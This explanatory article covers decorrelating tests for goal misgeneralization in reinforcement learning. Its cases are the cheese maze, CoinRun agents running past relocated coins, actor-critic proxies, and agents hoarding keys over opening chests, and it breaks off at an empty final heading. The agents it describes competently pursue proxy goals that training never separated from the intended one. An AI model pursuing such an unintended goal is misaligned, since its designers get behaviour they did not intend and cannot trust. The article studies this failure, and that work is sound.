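# Decorrelating test environments and how much one broken correlation rules out

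## What is a decorrelating test?

A decorrelating test separates features that always occurred together in training to find out which of them an AI agent is pursuing. In a simple maze game, for example, the agent may be rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is always in the top left corner. An agent that reliably reaches the cheese might be following the cheese or heading for the corner. To find out which, a tester puts the cheese somewhere else and watches where the agent goes. In the best-known case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses to explain the problem to general readers, a coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

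### Why reward leaves the goal open

The agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. For example, the agent might be a mouse on a grid with walls. At each step it moves up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a move, and in practice this is a neural network. If the mouse reaches the cheese, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely.

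Later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its fourth move scores 0.9³, or 0.729, and a mouse that takes six moves scores 0.590, so training favours short routes. Each episode takes place in a level, a freshly generated maze with its own walls and starting square. After training on enough levels, the mouse goes straight to the cheese in mazes it has never seen.

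Now suppose that the program generating the levels always puts the cheese in the top left corner. A second reward rule could pay 1 for the first arrival in that corner and nothing for cheese. Every walk through these levels, successful or not, would earn the same score under both rules. The algorithm works only from moves and scores, so it would make the same adjustments under either rule. The reward therefore doesn't favour a mouse that goes for cheese over one that goes for the corner, and adding more levels of the same kind would not change that.

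A cue is any feature of a situation that an agent's behaviour could track, such as a coin, a colour, a place or a direction. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the agent to pursue, here the cheese. A proxy is a different goal that earns about the same reward in training, here the corner. Cues or goals are perfectly correlated if they go together in every training situation. A decorrelating test is a test situation that separates cues that went together in training, so that different goals call for different behaviour. Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal describes only its behaviour, and the agent need not contain any explicit representation of the goal.

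*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in general form. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. This condition is slightly weaker than the one in the cheese example, where the two rules agree on bad walks as well as on the best ones. The paper proves that if the two goals diverge badly somewhere outside training, and the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, then the method may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong goal in new situations.

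The result shows what is possible, not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the agents that do well than others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to the built-in biases of the network and algorithm, and to accidents such as the random numbers that training starts from. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the proxies that agents learn to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rely on simpler features or are rewarded more often. These are reasonable guesses about tendencies, but they do not establish what a particular mouse has learned.

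The reward also has no mistake to correct. The designers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese and rewarded it for doing so, but several goals are consistent with that reward. Shah and colleagues distinguish this case from specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong and an agent exploits the error.

### Four ways to break a correlation

A tester who wants to pull two cues apart has four basic moves:

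- Relocate a cue: put the cheese in the bottom right corner instead of the top left.
- Randomize a cue: put the cheese on a random open square, a new one in each test level.
- Remove a cue: take away the monsters in a game where the agent learned to collect shields against them, and see whether it goes on collecting shields.
- Put two cues in conflict: train the agent to reach a yellow line, then offer it a yellow gem and a red line.

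Relocating the object is the simplest option, but a fixed new position creates a new correlation, because the cheese is now always in the bottom right corner. Randomizing the position avoids this, and Langosco and colleagues did so for both their coin and their cheese. But in some random levels the cheese is close to its old position or on the way there, and we learn little from those levels.

The removal example comes from Shah and colleagues, though in their version the agent removes the monsters itself, using shields. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield destroys the monster that runs into it. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having, and then let it run for 200 steps. In the longer run, it often destroyed every monster but kept picking up shields,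 and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The correlation was strong but imperfect, because the short-episode agent did eat some apples in training and never received a reward for a shield.

Conflict tests suit cues that belong to a single object and so cannot be moved apart, such as its colour and shape. They also show that which cue is "intended" depends on the designers, and no amount of training data can settle it. An agent that picks the yellow gem over the red line has gone wrong only if the designers meant it to collect lines. Brown and Young (2026) run such tests in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They train agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then place each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering every pair from a set of 24. They run 100 episodes in each of the resulting 276 test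 environments and record which object the agent reaches first.

### When a level tells two goals apart

Moving the cheese does not guarantee that a level separates the two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact criterion. Let $R$ be the true goal, their name for the intended goal, and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in level $\theta$ when $R$ sets the rewards. The level is non-distinguishing if

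$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short by the true goal. A constant $C$ sets how far short: in a $C$-distinguishing level, some such policy earns less than the best possible true score by more than $C$. With $C=0$, every level belongs to one class or the other.

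The criterion applies in only one direction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether a level can penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy, so it doesn't matter whether pursuing the true goal would also satisfy the proxy.

Their main example is the cheese maze, played on a 13-by-13 grid. Episodes end when the mouse eats the cheese or after 128 steps. If the cheese is in the top left corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. The level is also non-distinguishing if walls seal off that corner, because every policy then scores zero under both goals and so ties for best.

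In the next example, the cheese is four moves from the mouse and well away from the corner, and the mouse can reach both. A policy that walks to the corner and stays there until time runs out is optimal for the proxy but earns 0 under the true goal, where the maximum is 0.729. The level is therefore distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.729. If walls seal off the cheese, however, every policy earns 0 under the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing even though the cheese has moved.

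Moving the cheese doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that habitually heads for the corner if the cheese still lies on the path to the corner. Suppose it sits halfway along the only corridor leading there. The first mouse walks down the corridor to get the cheese, and the second runs into it on the way to the corner. Both eat it, so a tester would see the same behavior.

This level still counts as distinguishing under the formal criterion. Eating the cheese ends the episode, so no policy can ever reach the corner. Every policy therefore scores zero on the proxy and ties as optimal for it, including policies that never touch the cheese. If the mouse could keep walking after eating, the level would no longer be distinguishing. Every shortest route to the corner would take the mouse to the cheese as fast as possible, so every policy optimal for the corner would also be optimal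 for the cheese. The two goals would then differ only in whether the mouse continues down the corridor after eating.

The gap arises because the criterion requires only that at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy do badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this in the full name of the class, "possibly proxy distinguishing". The criterion may be enough for training, but testing a finished agent requires a level where we would expect a corner-seeker to behave visibly differently from a cheese-seeker. One example is a level with the cheese to the right of the mouse and the corner to its left.

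### Wrong goal or lost skill

Suppose the tester moves the cheese and the mouse bumps against a wall until time runs out. This failure is almost no evidence about the mouse's goal, because a lost cheese-seeker and a lost corner-seeker would both behave this way. It is a capability failure, meaning that the agent's competence did not carry over to the new situation. In goal misgeneralization, the agent remains competent in the new situation but pursues an unintended goal. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed treating capabilities and objectives as separate dimensions of robustness, since an agent's capabilities can carry over to a new environment when its objective does not. On this view, extra competence is welcome only if the goal is right, so a confused agent may be preferable to one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

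Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which they trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order alongside an expert bot that did so correctly. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles and followed the bot, incurring repeated penalties. The second result supports the claim that the agent's goal was to follow its partner, because it could still navigate. The second failure was also worse for the agent's score, since an agent that stands still scores about zero, whereas this one accumulated negative reward.

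Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's behaviour look goal-directed. On a small grid, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a mechanical rule with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a path leading efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test situation. That seems right for a decorrelating test, because an agent that can reach corners but can no longer reach cheese has not chosen between them.

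In practice, experimenters use simpler checks. Brown and Young separately count the episodes in which the agent reaches neither object within 200 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues check that agents that do poorly at reaching the cheese score well on the proxy in the same levels, which an incompetent agent would not.

One commenter on Mikulik's note objects to the division between skill and goal, pointing out that any behaviour, however clumsy, is optimal for some reward function, so one could always redescribe a lack of skill as an odd goal. The reply is that observers usually have more evidence than a single stretch of behaviour. For instance, they can retrain the agent slightly and see whether the missing skill quickly appears. This reply is good enough for the mouse in the maze, because the hypothesis that the mouse wants to bump into a particular wall, though possible, predicts nothing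 about the next maze.

### The green arrow

The idea of building such tests on purpose goes back at least to September 2019. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, suggested training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives differ. ("Inner alignment" is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective that its training rewarded.) Later that month he sketched an experiment in which an agent trains on small mazes whose exit is marked by a green arrow, then enters a larger maze with the arrow somewhere other than the exit. The agent might get lost or find the exit, but Hubinger wanted to demonstrate a third possible outcome, in which it navigates competently to the arrow.

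In this design the object is the proxy and the place is the intended goal, the reverse of the cheese maze. One reader replied that, on first seeing the larger maze, they could not tell which of the two the agent was supposed to reach. Another expected the change of size to cause trouble, because an agent trained on small mazes might break down in a big one, and the experimenter then couldn't tell from the test whether it had learned to seek arrows or exits. Hubinger worried that if an environment had too many proxies, the experimenter would be unable to tell which one the agent had learned.

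Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit him with the idea of a navigation task with a location as the proxy. Langosco and colleagues built a version with cheese in the corner of a maze, alongside the coin experiment in the game CoinRun.

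## What did relocating the coin in CoinRun show?

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to run and jump past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits to reach a coin at the far right, beside a tall wall that closes off the level. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The game's designers wanted to measure whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. Leaving the coin beside the wall in every level did no harm for that purpose, because they were testing skill.

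In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun to test whether an agent keeps the right goal in a new situation, which they called "objective robustness". Langosco and colleagues (2022) is the published version of this work, with further experiments. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested it with the coin at a random place it could reach.

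When the coin was moved, the agent still cleared the pits and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did this consistently across ten training runs with different random seeds.

As far as the researchers knew, the CoinRun experiment was the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, and it became the standard example. The networks were small even for the time. One training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and the network had no memory, so it chose each move from the current image alone. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

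The researchers suspect the agent learned to go right because "move as far right as possible" is a very simple rule in terms of actions. An agent can follow it without locating anything in the picture except the obstacles. Koch and colleagues accept that the reward did not settle which goal the agent should learn, which might make the test seem unfair. They think this is what makes the problem hard, because realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies that correlate with the reward throughout training and then stop doing so.

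Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same result, averaged over ten seeds. Two differences in their set-up make this more informative than a plain repeat. Their network had a memory, so forgetting a coin that had scrolled out of view does not fully explain the original result. They also trained the agent on almost 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as in the original experiment, and it still ran to the end.

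### Coins collected by accident

The relocated coin is often in the agent's way. Shah and colleagues, for example, chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid, which puts it on the same ground and platforms that the agent runs along. An agent whose only goal is to move right will therefore collect many coins, and each one ends the episode with full reward. To interpret an agent's score, we need to know how many coins it would have collected without pursuing them.

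Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues measured this directly in *CoinRun* (2023) while developing ACE, an agent meant to avoid the problem. They first trained a standard agent as in the original experiment, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with relocated coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. On its own, that figure would suggest that the agent wants coins but is only moderately good at getting them.

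They then ran a policy that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. This blind policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so a policy could achieve most of the trained agent's apparent success just by heading right.

That leaves a gap of 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 levels, the standard error on each percentage is about 0.2 points, so the gap is too large to be chance. But it may have nothing to do with coins. The blind policy runs into enemies and falls into lava, and once dead it can't collect a coin further along the level. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid hazards and getting stuck.

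To check, they watched the trained agent. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Since agents start at the left, it had already gone past the coin.

I would put more weight on the coins that the agent misses on the way than on its failure to turn back. In ordinary levels the coin is always ahead, so training never rewarded the agent for going back to fetch one, and it may not have learned how. Collecting a coin directly ahead requires no new skill beyond adjusting a jump.

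The blind policy is a flawed baseline because it differs from the trained agent both in ignoring coins and in playing badly. Langosco and colleagues instead made the coin invisible to the trained agent and measured how often the agent still captured it. The agent keeps all its skill at running and jumping, so any difference in how often it captures visible and invisible coins must come from seeing the coin.

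Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the relocated coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline. This doesn't quite fit the simplest explanation, that the agent ignored the coin. Seeing the coin seems to have affected its behavior somewhat, but far too little to say that it pursued coins.

Shah and colleagues ran the same kind of control on their own agent and found that its reward was nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible. This suggests that the agent collected coins only by bumping into them, and it is the cleanest evidence among these comparisons that an agent was ignoring the coin. The two invisible-coin results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks and training algorithms, and a weak attraction to coins may well appear in one agent and not in another.

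Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines, and agreed that Armstrong and colleagues' scoring method was reasonable. The papers also measure different things. Armstrong and colleagues report the share of levels in which the agent gets the coin, while Langosco and colleagues plot failures, separating episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end from those in which it dies or gets stuck.

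Armstrong's agent got no coin in 40.87% of levels, but that figure is not a rate of goal misgeneralization, because in some of those levels the agent died or never got going. In one level, the coin is close to some monsters and the trained agent stays on the left, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level.

### Heading right or heading for the wall

Relocating the coin showed that the agent isn't pursuing the coin, but it didn't establish that the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level. In an ordinary CoinRun level, the coin and a tall wall are both at the furthest point to the right. Relocating the coin separates it from the wall and the far right, but leaves those two together. An agent that always moves right and an agent that heads for a tall wall would both run past the coin and finish in the same place.

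The 2021 version of the paper switches between these descriptions. In one passage the proxy is to reach the far right end of the level, and in another it is to "move right". In the published version, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain the behaviour, such as navigating towards a tall, left-facing wall. This ambiguity doesn't affect the main claim, because either proxy would be the wrong goal, but it matters for predicting what the agent will do next.

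So they also broke the second correlation, by letting the agent walk through the end wall and keep going. The two proxies now lead to different behaviour. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshoots, while one whose goal is to move right should go straight through.

In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and came out on the other side. If the cases are independent, this makes it unlikely that the agent would stop at the wall more than about 2.6% of the time. Koch and colleagues concluded that the policy's objective is "move right" rather than "move to the wall".

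This is open to some doubt because the episode ended at the coin in training, so the agent never had to stop at a wall or return to one. An agent that was in some sense attracted to walls, but had never practised stopping, might also run through. The same worry about missing skills came up with coins behind the agent.

I think the researchers' description is still better, because a goal here is only a summary of behaviour, and "move right" predicts what the agent did on both sides of the wall. But other descriptions also fit the test results. For example, an agent trying to get to the rightmost point it can reach would also pass through.

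### The critic valued something else

So far we have looked at only one of the agent's two outputs. The agent uses an actor-critic method, and a single neural network processes the picture and feeds two smaller parts. The actor gives the probability of each possible move, and the critic gives a single number, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come.

During training, the critic's estimates help determine which moves the algorithm reinforces. If a move turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose it again. When the agent plays, only the actor chooses moves, so the agent can move away from a situation that the critic rates highly.

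We can work out what a critic that had understood the game would do. The discount in these experiments was 0.999 per step, so with a coin $k$ steps away, and an agent certain to reach it, the correct value is

$$V = 10 \times 0.999^{k}.$$

This comes to about 9.9 for a coin ten steps away and about 9.0 for one a hundred steps away. The training code rescales rewards, so the critic's raw outputs are on a different scale. Such a critic should output a higher value when a coin comes into reach in the middle of a level, and zero at an end wall with no coin left.

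Koch and colleagues compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin visible. The values were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin had no significant effect at any stage. Like the actor, the critic had failed to learn that reward depended on the coin.

The researchers also tried to find which part of the image raised the critic's estimate. They computed how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel and found that the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They relied only on the size of the effect because its sign was often hard to interpret, with buzzsaws sometimes seeming to raise the estimate. Based on these sensitivity maps alone, they say the wall appears more important than the coin, but the coin might still have some influence.

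The comparison of the 950 images is better evidence than the maps because it measures the estimate with and without the coin.

The permeable wall then showed that the actor and critic had learned different proxies. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaks at around the 35th step, when the agent is just to the left of the wall, where the coin would usually be in training. If the actor were steering towards whatever the critic rated highest, the agent would stay there, but it walks through the wall instead.

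The actor and critic can learn different goals, even though the critic helps train the actor, because those goals don't conflict in ordinary levels. Moving right brings the agent closer to the wall, which raises the critic's estimate, so training reinforces moving right. The actor never visits the far side of a wall during training, so it never receives a correction for going too far. It can therefore succeed in training with the simpler habit of moving right. The researchers describe this rule as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because moving right stands in for reaching the wall, which stands in for getting the coin.

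Fixing the critic might not fix the agent. Koch and colleagues point out that a gap between the actor and the critic could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation, since the actor could still settle on a shortcut that agrees with the critic only in training.

Anyone who inferred this agent's goal from its critic's value estimates alone would have concluded that the goal was to be next to the wall, and would have predicted the wrong behaviour all 114 times. The estimates were informative about the critic but a poor guide to what the agent would do when a correlation that had always held in training was broken.

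### A network that seemed to value the coin

An earlier study had seemed to find that a CoinRun network assigned value to the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a small network on ordinary levels until it failed only about one level in 200, then examined how it worked.

Their main tool was attribution, which divides a network's output into contributions from the things it detects. They grouped the activity of a layer partway through the network into a handful of features. To see what each feature responded to, they looked at the patches of game image that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and another to coins. Attribution then showed how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate. Coins usually raised it and enemies usually lowered it, as one would expect of an agent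 that had learned to pursue the coin and avoid enemies.

One episode made the coin feature look especially convincing. The critic's estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The researchers traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin. So a coin, or something that looked like one, could raise the estimate. The shape was also next to a wall, which may be relevant.

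They also checked some of their features by editing the network. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. This is strong evidence that the agent used that feature to stay alive. But they made such edits only for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left. For the coin, they found a feature that contributed positively to the critic's estimate, although they had no comparable evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on it.

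In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post that accompanied the 2021 paper, jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021) ran the earlier study's published network on levels with relocated coins. Although the network's critic appeared to value coins, the agent ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by accident. Their own network behaved the same way.

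jbkjr and Langosco then repeated the attribution analysis on the relocated levels, where the coin now generally received no positive value. On ordinary levels a single feature had picked out coins, but on these levels several features responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers found these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, and how it detected coins seemed to depend on what was around them.

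They followed the critic's estimate through one whole episode with a relocated coin, a simpler measurement that they thought was clearer. The estimate plausibly reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the earlier study, replied to the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His reservations were about the comparison of the two attribution analyses, and they are worth going through, because each offers another reason why the coin's value might seem to disappear:

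- There are two versions of CoinRun. Hilton and colleagues trained their network on the original, which shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the corner of the picture. The relocated levels came from a later version without the squares. The test therefore changed more than the position of the coin, and some of the difference could come from the change of version.
- jbkjr and Langosco used the relocated levels both to choose which features to look at and to measure how much each contributed. The original coin feature might still have contributed something, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the relocated ones.
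- If the coin feature really did contribute less, there are two possible reasons. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might give the same response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.
- The sample patches show only what activates a feature most strongly. A feature that responds only slightly to coins could still have coins in most of its samples, so a patch gallery full of coins doesn't make it a coin detector.

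These points weaken the claim that the attributions changed because the coin moved. They don't affect the main experiment, in which Koch and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on the later version of the game. The middle two points also don't apply to the 950-image comparison of the critic's final output with and without a coin, because it involved no choice of features.

There is also a more basic reason to be wary of the original finding, and Hilton and colleagues had already identified it. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary level, so training doesn't determine how the network should divide the credit between them. Suppose that the estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. We can write the rise as

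$$\Delta V = a\,c + b\,w,$$

where $c$ is 1 if a coin is visible and 0 if not, and $w$ is the same for the wall. In training, $c$ and $w$ are always equal, so any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 2 will do equally well. Hilton and colleagues give two examples: the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

The critic's estimate is ambiguous in the same way as the reward, and only a level that separates the coin from the wall shows how much each contributes. The estimate changes by $a$ when only the coin is in view and by $b$ when only the wall is. When Koch and colleagues tested a critic on the 950 images, the end of the level raised its estimate a great deal and the coin made no significant difference, so for that network $a$ was close to zero and $b$ accounted for nearly all of the rise.

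The network in the earlier study is harder to explain. If it simply added contributions, as in the formula, a positive contribution from the coin on ordinary levels would mean that $a$ was positive, so a coin on its own should also raise the estimate. In the relocated levels it generally didn't. One possible explanation is that the network responds to a coin mainly when there is a wall beside it, so the contributions don't simply add up. The yellow-brown shape next to a wall would fit this explanation. The change of game version could also explain the result, and running the same network on relocated coins in the original version would help to decide between the two.

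If the network does depend on context in this way, the agent may not have recognized the relocated coin, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. The agent is always at the centre of the picture and, on ordinary levels, the coin is always ahead of it, so coins never appear in the left half of the picture, as Hilton and colleagues noted. An agent that has just jumped over a coin therefore sees one where it never saw one in training. Relocating the coin can't show whether the agent ran past because it didn't care about the coin or because it failed to recognize it, since the behaviour is the same in both cases.

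## What did changing the ratio of keys to chests show?

The coin test separated two things that happened to appear together. Other proxies are tied more closely to the intended goal because they are a means of reaching it, and in 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed an experiment with one of these. An agent walks through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by stepping onto it, and it opens a chest by stepping onto it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels have many chests and few keys, and the test levels have the reverse.

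Barnett hoped the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible. With chests everywhere in training, an agent carrying a key would hardly need to look for one to open. In the test levels it would then waste time collecting keys it couldn't use. He compared this to people still craving calories, which were scarce for our ancestors, even though food is now plentiful.

Collecting keys is an instrumental proxy, a goal that is useful only as a means to the intended one. It was never perfectly correlated with the intended goal. Picking up a key earned no reward in training, so the agent had some evidence that collecting keys was not the intended goal. In the test, a key still opens a chest, but the number of useful keys changes. The agent can use every key when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but when there are 10 keys and 3 chests, seven of the keys are useless and collecting each one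 takes time.

### Why hoarding is cheap in training

Suppose the next scarce object is always 12 steps away and the next plentiful one is always 4 steps away. One agent uses each key to open a chest before fetching another key. A second agent collects every key before opening any chest.

| Level | Agent | Steps at which chests open | Chests open by step 50 | Discounted score, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
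| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | alternates | 16, 32, 48 | 3 | 2.91 |
| Training: 3 keys, 10 chests | hoards | 40, 44, 48 | 3 | 2.87 |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | alternates | 16, 32, 48 | 3 | 2.91 |
| Test: 10 keys, 3 chests | hoards | 52, 64, 76 | 0 | 2.82 |

If episodes last 50 steps, both agents open three chests in the training level. In the test level the hoarder spends its first 40 steps on keys and runs out of time before it reaches a chest.

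The last column removes the time limit and discounts rewards by 0.999 per step, the rate that Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. used. Hoarding now lowers the score by 1.2% in training and 3.2% at test. Training therefore does penalize hoarding, but so little that an agent could keep hoarding and still score almost as well as possible. How much hoarding lowers the test score depends mostly on whether time runs out.

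### What the agent did

Langosco and colleagues built Barnett's game by adapting Heist, a maze game from the same collection as CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

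The top right corner of the picture shows the keys the agent is carrying. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these keys, leaving the remaining chests closed.

The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because keys are a less sparse target than chests. The agent must pick up a key before it can open each chest, so it collects keys earlier than it opens chests, and at least as often.

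The evidence for goal misgeneralization is weaker here than in CoinRun. The agent's average score was much lower in the test levels than in training, but an agent that got lost would also score lower. The case therefore depends on the agent's observed behavior, which the researchers describe with words like "routinely" and "occasionally" but don't count.

### Four explanations for the same hoarding

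At least four hypotheses about the agent fit this behaviour:

- It values keys for their own sake and opens chests only when it happens to run into them.
- It values both keys and chests, and the keys are worth enough to it to justify the delay.
- It follows a fixed routine of collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco suggested this reading, and asked whether the agent went on to open every chest when it didn't get stuck on its inventory.
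- It values only chests but plans badly, for instance because it can't work out that it already has enough keys.

In the first three, the agent would be competently doing the wrong thing. Bad planning would be closer to a capability failure, and it is a serious possibility here. In training, the agent never had more keys than it could use, so getting every key it saw worked in nearly every situation. It therefore didn't need to learn to compare the number of keys it held with the number of chests left.

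The inventory chase is limited evidence that the agent learned to pursue keys for their own sake. An agent following the fixed routine would do the same if it mistook the drawn keys for keys in the maze, because it would never finish the first stage. That mistake is a failure of perception. The agent probably had little chance to correct it in training, where it could soon spend any key it picked up and the display would seldom have been full.

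A similar problem came up with an OpenAI agent trained to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Making the pickaxe normally takes a long series of steps, beginning with punching trees for wood. When Karolis Ramanauskas gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start, it still began by punching trees and making the basic tools. The *team shard status report* (2022), from a small group studying what reinforcement-learning agents come to value, treats this as slight evidence that the agent valued the intermediate steps themselves.

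The report also gives two reasons for doubt. Training gave smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, so the agent may have been rewarded for valuing them. The agent was also not very capable and may have been making mistakes. Another problem with the test is that a diamond pickaxe requires wooden sticks and a crafting table as well as diamonds, so an agent holding only diamonds should still punch a tree, though it doesn't need the basic tools.

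### Writing keys and chests into one goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the game and wrote the proxy as a weighted mix. It pays $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. If the agent collects $K$ keys and opens $H$ chests, its total before discounting is

$$(1-\eta)K + \eta H.$$

An agent with $\eta$ close to 0 cares almost only about keys, and one with $\eta$ close to 1 cares almost only about chests. The researchers used this reward to describe what a misgeneralizing agent might be pursuing, and never trained on it.

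In the example's test level, with a 50-step limit and no discounting, the best plan when $\eta$ is below 0.5 is to collect all ten keys and open no chests. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the best plan is to collect nine keys and open one chest, which resembles the behaviour that Langosco and colleagues described. Above 0.75, the best plan is to collect three keys and open three chests, exactly as an agent that cared only about chests would do. So an agent could pass this test while valuing a key almost a third as much as a chest.

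Shah and colleagues describe a similar range of goals in their shield game. At one end, the agent prefers shields to apples only while there are monsters around, as intended. At the other, it always prefers shields. The agent trained on short episodes fell between the two, since it shifted only partly towards apples once the monsters were gone. An agent may therefore have learned some of each goal, so asking which of the two it learned may be the wrong question.

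The harm that a small weight on the means can do depends on the environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an agent that has to wait in a common state, pass through an unpleasant intermediate state and then reach a valuable one, which sends it back to the start. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps, and the reward is −1 in the intermediate state and 20 in the valuable state. A full round then averages 102 steps and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly set the reward for the intermediate state to 1, a twentieth of the reward for the valuable state. Under this mistaken reward, a full round gives about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever gives 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

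Marklund and colleagues study rewards that are wrong from the start, whereas the reward for opening chests was correct. But their arithmetic applies to any agent that maximizes such a mix, wherever the mix came from. They expect serious harm when the agent can return to the means repeatedly but can reach the end only rarely. In the key game, the agent can pick up each key only once, so the hoarding must stop. The keys drawn in the inventory never run out, however, and an agent chasing them can waste the whole episode.

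### Levels that are only mostly distinguishing

In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They call the test levels only "mostly distinguishing" because the numbers of keys and chests don't determine the best route. The level generator makes each grid square a wall with probability 25%, then scatters the keys and chests over the open squares. In some levels, all the keys may lie along the shortest route through the chests, so an agent that hoards keys loses nothing. In others, walls seal off most of the keys.

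An agent whose only goal is to open chests should also hoard keys sometimes. If two keys lie side by side, far from any chest, it should take both, because the second key delays the first chest by a step or two and saves a long trip back. Collecting two keys in a row is therefore not evidence of an unintended goal. The training levels are also only approximately non-distinguishing, because the mixed goal favours collecting keys somewhat earlier than is best for opening chests.

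The proxy is hard to define precisely, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the agent was carrying. At most three chests can be opened in a test level, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably put too much weight on collecting them. This is a reasonable check, though an agent also picks up any key in its way. As in the cheese maze, agents that did poorly on the intended goal tended to score high on the proxy. Some of these agents came from experiments with regret-based training, which selects levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score.

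### Comparing the agent with hard-coded ones

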